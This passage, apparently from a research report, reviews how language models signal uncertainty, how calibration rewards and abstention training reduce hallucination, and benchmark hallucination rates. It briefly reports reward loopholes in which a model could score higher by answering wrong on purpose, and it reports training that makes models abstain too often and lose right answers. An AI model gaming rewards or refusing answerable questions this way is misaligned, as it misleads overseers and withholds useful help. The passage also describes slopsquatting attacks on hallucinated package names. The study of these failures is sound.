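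Models may also give more useful information when asked about something other than their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities. Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the standard tasks, the best rating for each model raised AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, by an average of 10.1 points in proprietary models and 8.4 in open ones. Choosing the best of the seven ratings afterwards probably inflates these gains a little.

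### How well researchers can read the signal

Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal numbers instead of its words. Recent probes score well. Those in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA and at least 0.997 on HaluEval, a test for detecting hallucinations. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports about 0.94 and 0.96 on the same two tests for three base models, so the signal doesn't depend on post-training.

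These figures are much higher than those for features that researchers found without training a full probe. The best single "uncertainty" feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in a small Gemma assistant scored 0.73 at predicting errors before the model answered.

But some of the tests are easier than catching a model's own mistakes. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request, so a probe could score well partly by detecting the style of a deliberate falsehood. Methods that compare a model's repeated answers did no better than chance on HaluEval, perhaps because they measure the model's confidence in its own answer, which doesn't help much in judging an answer from another source. When Kalai and colleagues used a similar check on models' own answers, it removed many of the errors.

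Other results depend heavily on the model and method. In *MultiHaluDet* (2026), probes mostly scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on two older 7-billion-parameter models, but P(True) and token probabilities scored at or below chance.

A probe can also score well without revealing self-knowledge. *Grounding Probes* (2026) scored 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth by giving the text to a separate "observer" model and reading that model's internal numbers. RAGTruth tests whether documents in the prompt support an answer, so the observer can compare the answer with the documents. Without a document to compare against, it couldn't check a birthday that neither model had learned.

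False beliefs are a harder problem. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether what it recalls is true. If a model has read many times that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, it may recall this as easily as a fact. Probes' high scores on TruthfulQA, which is full of such misconceptions, count somewhat against this view. However, probes learn from answers that people have already labeled true or false, and a model deciding whether to abstain has no such labels.

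### What an imperfect signal allows

Suppose a model would get 900 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong if it answered them all, and has an internal signal with an AUROC of 0.90. The model abstains whenever the signal falls below a chosen threshold. The table shows five thresholds, assuming that the signal follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers.

| Right answers withheld | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Abstentions | Share of given answers that are wrong |
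| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 5% | 855 | 43 | 102 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 810 | 30 | 160 | 3.6% |
| 20% | 720 | 17 | 263 | 2.3% |
| 40% | 540 | 6 | 454 | 1.1% |

The first step is worthwhile because the model avoids 57 wrong answers and loses 45 right ones. Going from the fourth row to the last, it loses another 180 right answers and avoids only 11 wrong ones. Because the two curves overlap, no threshold removes every error unless the model abstains on everything.

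The best threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the threshold in the second row scores highest, with 812 points. If a wrong answer loses 9 points instead, the threshold in the fourth row scores highest, with 567.

The effect of a threshold also depends on how often the model would be wrong if it answered every question. In the third row, 90 of the 160 withheld answers would have been right, so a user who saw all the abstentions might reasonably think the model abstains too often. On harder questions, where the model would get 500 right and 500 wrong, the same threshold would let through 450 right answers and 149 wrong ones, so about 25% of the given answers would be wrong. A threshold chosen on easy questions can therefore be too lax for hard ones.

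*Grounding Probes* shows the opposite problem, in which errors are rarer than expected. Its probes were well calibrated across a test set in which 35% of the answers contained hallucinations. On text from two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time, the probes' F1 score fell to about 0.40. F1 combines the share of hallucinations that the probes detect with the share of their warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

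Suppose that 20 of the 100 wrong answers in the first example are false beliefs, which produce the same signal as right answers. The third row's threshold would then let through 18 of the false beliefs and 24 of the other 80 errors, or 42 instead of 30. Even the strictest threshold in the table would let through about 17 errors instead of 6. To remove the false beliefs, developers would have to correct them in training or have the model check its answers against an outside source.

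## How much of the overconfidence can training remove?

Overconfidence may be easier to reduce than false beliefs, which are slow to correct because developers have to find each one. A developer who has enough questions with known answers can reward a model for stating the right level of confidence, without first finding out which facts it lacks.

### A reward for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and then a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The model earns 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between *q* and that result:

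- a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- a wrong answer earns −*q*²

They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". To see what it encourages, suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. The average reward is

*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The subtracted term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by stating the true probability as its confidence, and its average reward is then *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, stating 90% gives 0.27 and stating 100% gives 0.20. An answer with a 20% chance gives at most 0.04 on average.

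Rewarding calibration alone would be a mistake because it can favor wrong answers. Without the point for a right answer, a model that gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and states 60%, loses 0.24 on average. It could instead give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% and lose nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that large models may learn to do this under earlier methods that reward only calibration.

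The choice of penalty matters too. A logarithmic penalty is also lowest when the stated confidence is right, but unlike the squared gap, it has no upper limit. With this penalty, the 60% answer would score about 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would still score 0. The model would score higher by being wrong on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same loophole. A larger bonus for right answers would lower the 65% threshold, but never to zero.

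RLCR is closely related to tests that state a penalty for mistakes. Suppose a grader picks a confidence threshold *t* at random between 0 and 1 and counts an answer only if the model's stated confidence is above *t*. A counted answer scores 1 − *t* if it is right and −*t* if it is wrong. The average score over all thresholds is exactly half the RLCR reward, so RLCR trains a model for the whole range of these penalties.

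### What the reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For comparison, they trained another copy that was rewarded only for correct answers, and a separate classifier to estimate whether that copy's answers were correct. The table shows accuracy and the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

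| Model | Right, HotpotQA | Gap, HotpotQA | Right, six other sets | Gap, six other sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| The same, with a confidence classifier | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The model rewarded only for right answers was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA, and the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was also 37 points. Its error rate and gap match on the other question sets too, which suggests that it stated 100% confidence almost every time. RLCR removed nearly all of this overconfidence on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other sets, it roughly halved the base model's gap.

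RLCR also made the model somewhat better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC, the measure of separation from the previous section, rose from 0.54 in the base model to 0.69 on HotpotQA, and to 0.68 on the other datasets. Rescaling the confidence numbers could not have produced this gain. On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the model rewarded only for right answers (lower is better). But a program that stated 62% confidence for every answer would have scored about 0.235, so most of the improvement came from a sensible overall level of confidence rather than from spotting particular mistakes.

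The results on maths were similar. After training on 15,000 problems, the model had a gap of 10 points, compared with 26 for the model rewarded only for right answers, and its accuracy was nearly the same. On five non-maths sets, its gap was 25 points instead of 49, and its accuracy was 1.6 points lower.

Damani and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty, written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, before the reinforcement learning. This narrowed the gaps further, to 8 points on maths and 18 elsewhere, but accuracy outside maths fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. They suspect that the imitation training made the model lose some of its knowledge.

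An RLCR model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, so the analysis might explain its smaller gap. Damani and colleagues tested this by having the model rewarded only for right answers write an analysis too. Its gap on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The RLCR model had a gap of 9 points even without the analysis, so the reward matters much more than the analysis.

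### Training a model to abstain

Training can teach a model to abstain instead of stating its confidence and leaving the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. The simplest way is to find questions the model keeps getting wrong and train it to reply "I don't know" to them. Gekhman and colleagues' version, described earlier, cut wrong answers by more than half but also eliminated some right ones.

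Reinforcement learning can teach abstention without a list of such questions, by giving partial credit for "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of this credit controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination. But in practice, the training can go wrong in two opposite ways.

Rewarding a model for a safe fallback can make it stop trying the harder task. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, built a maze game in which a small network could head for the exit, worth 1 point, or for a safe square, worth 0.4 points but much easier to reach. Two standard algorithms soon produced a policy that went to the safe square every time. Once a policy almost never reaches the exit, training has hardly any successes to reinforce, so the policy keeps choosing the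 safe square. When the safe square was worth only 0.1 points, the policy almost never used it.

The opposite failure is that the model never tries abstaining. Common training algorithms generate several attempts at a question and reinforce the ones that score above the others. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under its scoring rule, a higher threshold lowers all the scores equally if every attempt is an answer. The comparison between attempts then stays the same, so the model learns nothing about the penalty for answering.

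This is one way human text could hold back later training. If a model says "I don't know" 1% of the time, as in the earlier birthday example, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no abstention to reinforce. Developers can get around this by telling the model in the prompt that it may abstain, as Terven and colleagues did.

Arora and colleagues deal with the collapse into constant abstention by changing what training maximises. Instead of the average reward, they use

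(1 − *c*) log(chance of success) + *c* log(1 − chance of error)

where *c* is between 0 and 1 and sets how cautious the model should be. If the chance of success falls from 1% to 0.1%, the average reward drops by less than 0.01, but the logarithm drops by 2.3. A model that abstains on everything therefore still gets a strong push towards solving problems.

They used this method to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems at five levels of caution. The prompt stated the level, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". They tested the model on AIME, a difficult American school competition. It gave wrong answers to 79.1% of the problems at the least cautious setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, where its success rate was only 3.1 points lower.

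This is a large reduction in errors with little lost, but the cautious model still answered too often. At that setting *c* was 0.8, so abstaining was worth 80% of a right answer, and answering would raise the average reward only if the answer had more than an 80% chance of being right. The success rate can't have been above 17.8%, so at most two thirds of the answers it gave were right. Some of the extra answering may be by design, because the logarithms encourage more attempts than the average reward would.

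The change also appeared in the models' written reasoning. A model trained only for right answers wrote "I'll guess" before giving an unsupported number, while the new model wrote that it wasn't confident and abstained.

Caution doesn't always reduce success. Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine ends the game. When the model received half credit for surviving without finishing the board, it finished 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. A model trained only to finish finished 67.4% and hit a mine in 17.0%. They suggest that safe moves lead to positions where the board is easier to finish.

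Terven and colleagues had less success with Qwen3-14B on trivia. They tried four variants of reinforcement learning, each with only 504 training questions. They also trained a separate selector, which estimated the chance that each of the original model's answers was right and showed the answer only if that chance was above a stated threshold. The table, calculated from their figures, gives approximate results per 100 questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The reinforcement learning row shows the highest-scoring variant.

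| Method | Right, TriviaQA | Wrong, TriviaQA | Right, NQ-Open | Wrong, NQ-Open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, told the threshold | 45 | 34 | 15 | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Separate selector | 26 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Both methods removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers on TriviaQA, but reinforcement learning also halved the number of right ones. Results differed so much between training runs that Terven and colleagues couldn't tell which variant was best. The selector, which they trained on TriviaQA, did worse on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Only about 57% of the answers it showed there were right, so at thresholds of 65% and 85% it would have scored higher by withholding every answer.

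### Questions without an answer key

All these methods need a person or program to mark the answers. That works for trivia and maths, but much less well for questions like whether to accept a contract or why a novel's ending disappoints. On such questions, a model's confidence depends on how well its training generalises.

There is some evidence that the benefits of training carry over to questions outside the training data. RLCR's improvement on datasets it hadn't trained on is one example. Arora and colleagues also tested their maths-trained model on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that can't be answered as asked, on subjects including history, medicine and moral dilemmas. As the prompt called for more caution, the model's F1 score for abstaining rose from 0.47 to 0.68. The Qwen developers' own assistant of the same size scored 0.59. So a model can learn from maths problems to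 abstain on subjects such as medicine, at least when the prompt tells it to be careful.

But the transfer is incomplete. A 21-point gap on unfamiliar questions is still large, and Terven and colleagues' selector fell short on questions quite similar to its training questions.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from right answers being marked wrong. Terven and colleagues' program counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed answer, apart from minor differences in form. They reviewed 150 responses and found 40 right answers that the program had marked wrong. The sample was not representative, so this doesn't give an overall error rate. Correcting just these cases raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, close to the zero it would get by always abstaining. The program had marked the training answers the same way, so training may have lowered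 the selector's confidence in some right answers.

Damani and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence was consistent, which can be done without an answer key. They asked each question several times and added up the model's average confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but above it on unfamiliar datasets, though still lower than those of the model rewarded only for right answers. A developer could presumably reward a model for keeping its totals within 100% on questions without an answer key. But a model could do that and still be wrong, for example by always giving 90% confidence to the same misconception.

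Calibration is hard to define where experts disagree about what a right answer would be. If a model gives 70% confidence that the ending of a story is disappointing, there is no agreed way to score that answer, so we can't compare its confidence with its accuracy. A model can still overclaim, for instance by reporting that historians agree when they don't, and someone can check that claim.

### Do pretraining habits come back?

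Post-training starts from a model that has learned to continue human text, so the model might return to simply continuing text when a task looks less like a conversation. In one small example, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to say what sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays when asked in a chat, but made one up when the prompt lacked the chat format.

Role play could have a similar effect. When Xu and colleagues told models to answer as an expert, the models expressed more confidence without becoming more accurate. The user may want that confidence in a short story, where a doctor should sound like a doctor and nobody is misled if the story is clearly fiction. It becomes a problem when someone writes "act as my doctor" and then takes the advice.

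Long documents may be harder than single questions. "I don't know" is a natural reply to a question, but a four-page company history needs a date or a name in hundreds of places, and writers of company histories seldom say that they couldn't find one. The experiments above don't show how well abstention would work in long documents, because they scored one final answer at a time or, in Minesweeper, the result of a short game. Arora and colleagues say they haven't tested coding agents or long tasks.

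Further training can make a model's confidence less accurate. Damani and colleagues found that rewarding right answers on HotpotQA raised the gap between confidence and accuracy on other question sets from 40 to 46 points. They also cite Kirichenko and others (2025), who found that training models to reason often made them worse at abstaining. When Arora and colleagues adjusted the credit for abstention during training, the model could stop abstaining.

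In all these cases, though, the later training encouraged guessing, so they aren't evidence that pretraining habits return by themselves. A cleaner test would be to take a model that had learned to abstain and train it further on something unrelated to confidence, such as translation. If it then drifted back towards the base model's way of answering, that would suggest post-training had only hidden the old habit. If it didn't, developers would mainly need to keep rewarding calibration, or at least stop rewarding guesses, in the last stages of training.

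### Right answers lost

A model with an imperfect internal signal can't withhold all its wrong answers without also withholding some right ones. The measured losses vary widely, mostly because the withheld guesses differed in accuracy. On AIME, Arora and colleagues' cautious setting removed about 70 wrong answers and 3 right ones per 100 problems, so only about 4% of the removed answers were right. On TriviaQA, Terven and colleagues' best variant removed about 28 wrong answers and 24 right ones, so about 46% of the removed answers were right.

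Withholding even these answers may have been correct, since a model with a threshold of 65% or 85% should not give an answer that has a 46% chance of being right. Someone settling a bet in a pub might still prefer to see such answers. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

These losses are an argument against abstention, but a model can avoid overconfidence without abstaining. It can answer "probably Lisbon, about 60%". If 60% of such answers are right, the model isn't overconfident, and its mistakes aren't hallucinations under the narrower definition from the first section. RLCR shows that a model can learn to do this with almost no loss of accuracy on questions like those it trained on. The remaining difficulty is that people may ignore the stated probability.

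### Will users accept less confident answers?

Raters prefer assertive wording, which suggests that many users might not welcome models that express more doubt. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained far more often than the older o4-mini and was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA. OpenAI also says that under its published guidelines, it is better for a model to admit uncertainty than to give confident information that may be wrong.

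Developers may not have to choose one level of caution for everyone. Arora and colleagues trained a single model whose rate of abstaining depended on one sentence in the prompt. A hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different instructions. People who don't write such an instruction would get the default, which commercial pressure might keep too confident. Companies would then be choosing to leave in some overconfidence that training could remove.

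### Other traits of human text

Overconfidence learned from human text may not be permanent, since training seems to have weakened other traits that models learn from it. Post-training made GPT-4 much better at avoiding common misconceptions. Reasoning models also rounded their stated confidence less often than other models did, although developers probably never set out to reduce the rounding.

OpenAI notes that pretrained models rarely make spelling mistakes, although people make plenty. A model can learn the usual spelling from the text because most writers get most words right. Spelling is a poor comparison for overconfidence, though, because the text has no similar pattern showing which claims go beyond what the model knows.

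Arithmetic mistakes are a closer comparison to overconfidence, because finding them also requires a check. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, a model that had only imitated text got 56% of maths answers right, and rewarding right answers raised that to 73%. Whether training can remove a trait seems to depend more on whether anyone can check for it easily and often than on whether it came from people. Developers can check calibration this way wherever they have answer keys.

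Results from people who get feedback are also encouraging. In the experiment by Adams and Adams, feedback roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy. The American rain forecasters had an average gap of 3 points, which happens to match RLCR's on HotpotQA. Both results show that learners who are overconfident, or could easily have become so, can become well calibrated without knowing everything.

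But the comparison isn't entirely fair. Models get far more practice than the 14 people in that experiment, with thousands of marked answers. People, though, can learn from finding a task hard, an experience chatbots may lack. Forecasters also face the same kind of question every day, while a general assistant might be asked about tax law and then about an obscure footballer. In that respect the assistant is more like the overconfident physicians Plous describes, who see many different cases and don't always find out what happened.

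### Which part would remain for any learner?

Even a perfectly calibrated model gives some wrong answers, and only more knowledge or a source to look things up in can reduce their number. The same would be true of a machine that had learned only from cameras and thermometers.

Any learner that met unfamiliar questions would also show some overconfidence. A weather forecaster who is perfectly calibrated in a desert will be too sure of sunshine when she first moves to a rainy coast, though she has picked up no bad habits from anyone. A model that trains on questions it gets right 62% of the time may likewise be too confident on a harder set. The average gaps that Damani and colleagues report could come from this effect, from habits learned in pretraining, or from both. These averages also combine overconfidence on some questions with underconfidence on others.

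The part due to human text is whatever overconfidence would disappear if the model had learned the same facts from more carefully hedged writing and then gone through the same post-training. The pretraining experiment described earlier could measure this, but no one has run it, so existing results give only rough limits. On HotpotQA, RLCR's average gap was 3 points, so at most about 3 points of the overconfidence learned from human text can have remained after training there, on average. On unfamiliar questions the limit is about 21 points, so the contribution from human text could be substantial or zero.

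Tan and colleagues separate the causes in another way, this time for token probabilities. For Llama 3.1 on Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, the gap was 45 points with the assistant's probabilities and 25 with the base model's, which suggests that post-training added about 20. Rescaling the assistant's probabilities using answers that people had already marked reduced the gap to 5 points. So with marked answers, most of the base model's 25-point gap could also be corrected, whatever its cause.

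Tan and colleagues also trained a simple linear formula to convert the assistant's final internal numbers into those of the base model. This also reduced the gap to 25 points, without using any marked answers. Post-training had therefore distorted the base model's better-calibrated probabilities without destroying the information behind them. Zhao and colleagues found that stated overconfidence was fairly easy to reduce. Adjusting a few components of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen assistant cut its gap on PopQA from 65 points to 7. Neither method changes the model's answers, so it gives just as many wrong ones unless someone uses the better confidence figures to withhold some of them.

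Developers could also try to change pretraining itself. Santosh Vempala, who worked on the singleton theorems, suggested to IBM Think that pretraining might penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong next word. He warned that this could have side effects, because researchers don't fully understand why ordinary next-word prediction works so well. Changing post-training is safer in this respect, since developers can start again from the same base model if something goes wrong.

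Learning more doesn't always make it easier for a model to judge what it knows. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can decline a question in the language. A model that knows some Māori has to work out whether it knows enough to answer. Every subject a model has partly learned adds more cases like this, even if the people whose writing it learned from were perfectly candid about what they knew.

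## How often do current models still hallucinate?

Published hallucination rates run from about 1% to more than 90%, and much of the difference comes from which questions the tests use and what they count as a hallucination. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, note that GPT-5 models hallucinate at a rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On their own test, for which they deliberately sought obscure material, GPT-5's rate was 72%.

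### Wrong answers among the questions a model fails

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now runs on each major release. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without web search. The test's hallucination rate is

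wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model answers anyway when it can't answer correctly. Right answers don't appear in this formula, so a rate of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of a model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model gets 95 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other 5, for a rate of 100%. Another gets 20 right and 40 wrong, and declines the remaining 40, for a rate of 50%. The second model has the better rate but gave eight times as many false answers, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy.

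The latest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The page also gives each model a net score from −100 to 100, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. A score of 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the remaining figures for two of the leading models can be calculated, though only approximately because the published numbers are rounded.

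| | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partly right or not attempted | 10% | 37% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |

Fable, the most accurate model on the list, therefore gives a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Compared with Carbon, it gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions and 17 more wrong ones. Leaving aside partly right answers, about 24% of Fable's answers are wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's.

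Despite its 4%, Argon got fewer than half of the questions right. Its net score isn't among the top three, so it can't be above 46, and it was wrong on fewer than 5 questions in 100. These figures don't show whether Argon knows less than Fable or declines questions it could have answered.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model learns more answers and makes no new mistakes. If Fable learned the answers to half of the 10% of questions that it doesn't answer or gets only partly right, it would have 73% right, still 22% wrong, and 5% in neither group. Its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%.

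The hallucination rate now counts towards a widely quoted ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the company's Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed gave no credit for "I don't know", whereas this index discourages guessing, though somewhat clumsily. Under its weights, a model with Carbon's results would gain from answering more questions only if it had a better than 58% chance of being right on them. For a model with Fable's results, turning a few abstentions into right answers would barely change the combined score and might even lower it.

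### Why older figures can't be compared

Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and warns that this change alone lowers most models' scores. Removing easy questions lowers accuracy, but its effect on the hallucination rate is harder to predict because that rate excludes questions the model answered correctly.

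The older figures aren't entirely consistent with one another either, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the language model that grades the answers from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August 2026. It reported that all of that day's changes together moved most models by less than a point on the overall index, but it didn't give the effect on hallucination rates.

Models can still be compared within a version. On the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%. The most accurate model again guessed often. GPT-5.5 had a net score of 20 in April 2026, so it was wrong on about 37% of the questions, which gives a hallucination rate of about 86%.

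There is little sign so far that developers have trained their models on the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some questions private, and across 86 models the net scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

### Longer answers with citations

Models can easily abstain on a short factual question. HalluHard resembles ordinary use more closely, because it requires long answers over several turns. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. A typical legal question describes a criminal trial and asks whether the court should admit a piece of testimony. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns.

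Each question includes an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge built on a language model then picks out individual claims and searches for the evidence, opening the full text of the cited source, including PDFs, where necessary. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but according to that paper, the answers should not change over time.

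Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the judge instead looks for packages, functions and settings that don't exist. An answer with even one invented function counts as a hallucination. The programming figures are therefore percentages of answers, while the others are percentages of claims.

Fan and colleagues tested two leading models with and without web search. The table shows their hallucination rates.

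| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and lowered GPT-5.2's by about 16 percentage points. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

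These numbers are high partly because the standard is strict. A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so a rate of 60% doesn't mean 60% of the claims are false. Without search, the model also has to remember which paper or guideline contains each detail, which most experts would find difficult. Fan and colleagues also deliberately included little-known material, taking half of the research questions from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

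On about 120 claims from ten answers, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time about whether the source was real, and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time about support, so part of the disagreement reflects how hard support is to decide. The judge is accurate enough for us to trust a difference between 60% and 30%, but not one between 33.5% and 35.6%.

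The results date from February 2026, so they don't cover the newer models in the AA-Omniscience figures above. Among the models tested, newer and larger ones did better. The average fell from 85% for GPT-5-nano to 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5, and was 59% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

### What search fixes

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report separately how often the source itself was wrong. Subtracting this from the overall rate gives the rate of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

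| Model | Source invented or wrongly described | Real source, unsupported claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of the invented sources for both models. But GPT-5.2 still cited real papers for claims they didn't support, at nearly the same rate as without search.

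Fan and colleagues suggest a practical reason. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they filled in the details themselves. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which it could read. If so, many of these errors could disappear once models can read what they cite. But a model that has seen only a paper's title could say so, and these models often described the contents instead.

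This second kind of error is harder for users to notice. A reader can discover an invented paper by searching for its title, but has to read a real paper to discover that it doesn't contain a certain result. The two annotators needed about 10 hours to check their roughly 120 claims.

Search also doesn't prevent a model from relying on its earlier mistakes. On the questions that required citations, hallucination rates rose over the three turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. This fits the earlier finding that models treat an answer as more reliable when it seems to be their own. In programming conversations, hallucination rates fell over the turns, apparently because the conversations began with a broad request and narrowed to a specific fix, which left less to invent.

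More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reason for longer also tend to write more detailed answers with more citations, which gives them more chances to make errors.

### Obscure topics and made-up ones

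A high rate on HalluHard could mean that models readily make things up, or just that the questions require unusually precise knowledge. To look into this, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions. Some were about nonexistent artworks and research papers. Others had the same wording but were about real, obscure ones, such as pieces by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations.

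Models hallucinated more about obscure real items than about made-up ones, where they were more likely to abstain. Fan and colleagues suspect that obscure real items often leave some consistent trace in the training data, while made-up ones leave none. Those traces would give the model a small chance of guessing correctly, and training has rewarded it for trying.

This agrees with the earlier finding that a familiar name can lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer even when it has little other information, as when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he didn't write. A developer who tests abstention only with invented names will therefore probably overestimate how well the model abstains. Real but obscure people, such as a town councillor whose name appears once or twice in the training data, are a harder and more common case.

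There were far more abstentions on the short questions than on the long ones. The two sets had different questions, so length may not be the only reason. But this is some evidence for the earlier suspicion that a model that can say "I don't know" to a single question may not do so in the middle of a long answer.

The effect of reasoning again varied by model. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often, especially on questions about obscure items, while the DeepSeek models abstained less often.

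### Software packages that don't exist

Programs often depend on packages of code that other people have published. If a model invents a package name, the user usually gets an error message. But an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it, a technique called slopsquatting. Anyone who then follows the model's instructions installs that code.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) used 300 prompts to test small coding models that run on a user's own computer. Some prompts were designed to mislead a model into using a package that doesn't exist. The models invented packages mainly in response to these misleading prompts and seldom on routine tasks, so the results don't give a rate for everyday programming.

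More worryingly, about half of the packages the models hallucinated were already on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, as low-quality squats or lookalikes. A tool that only checks whether a package exists would approve all of these, so the study's detector adds a second check. Combining the detector with retries and a second model that took over after failures produced code free of hallucinated packages for 76% of the prompts.

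In HalluHard's programming questions, faulty function calls were more common than made-up imports or installation commands. Fan and colleagues suspect that these faulty calls have the same cause as unsupported claims about research papers. Function names and paper titles appear often online, but the details of how a function works or what a paper found may appear only in the full source. A model can therefore reproduce the name correctly but get the details wrong, as with the actor's birthday earlier.

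### Questions the public asks

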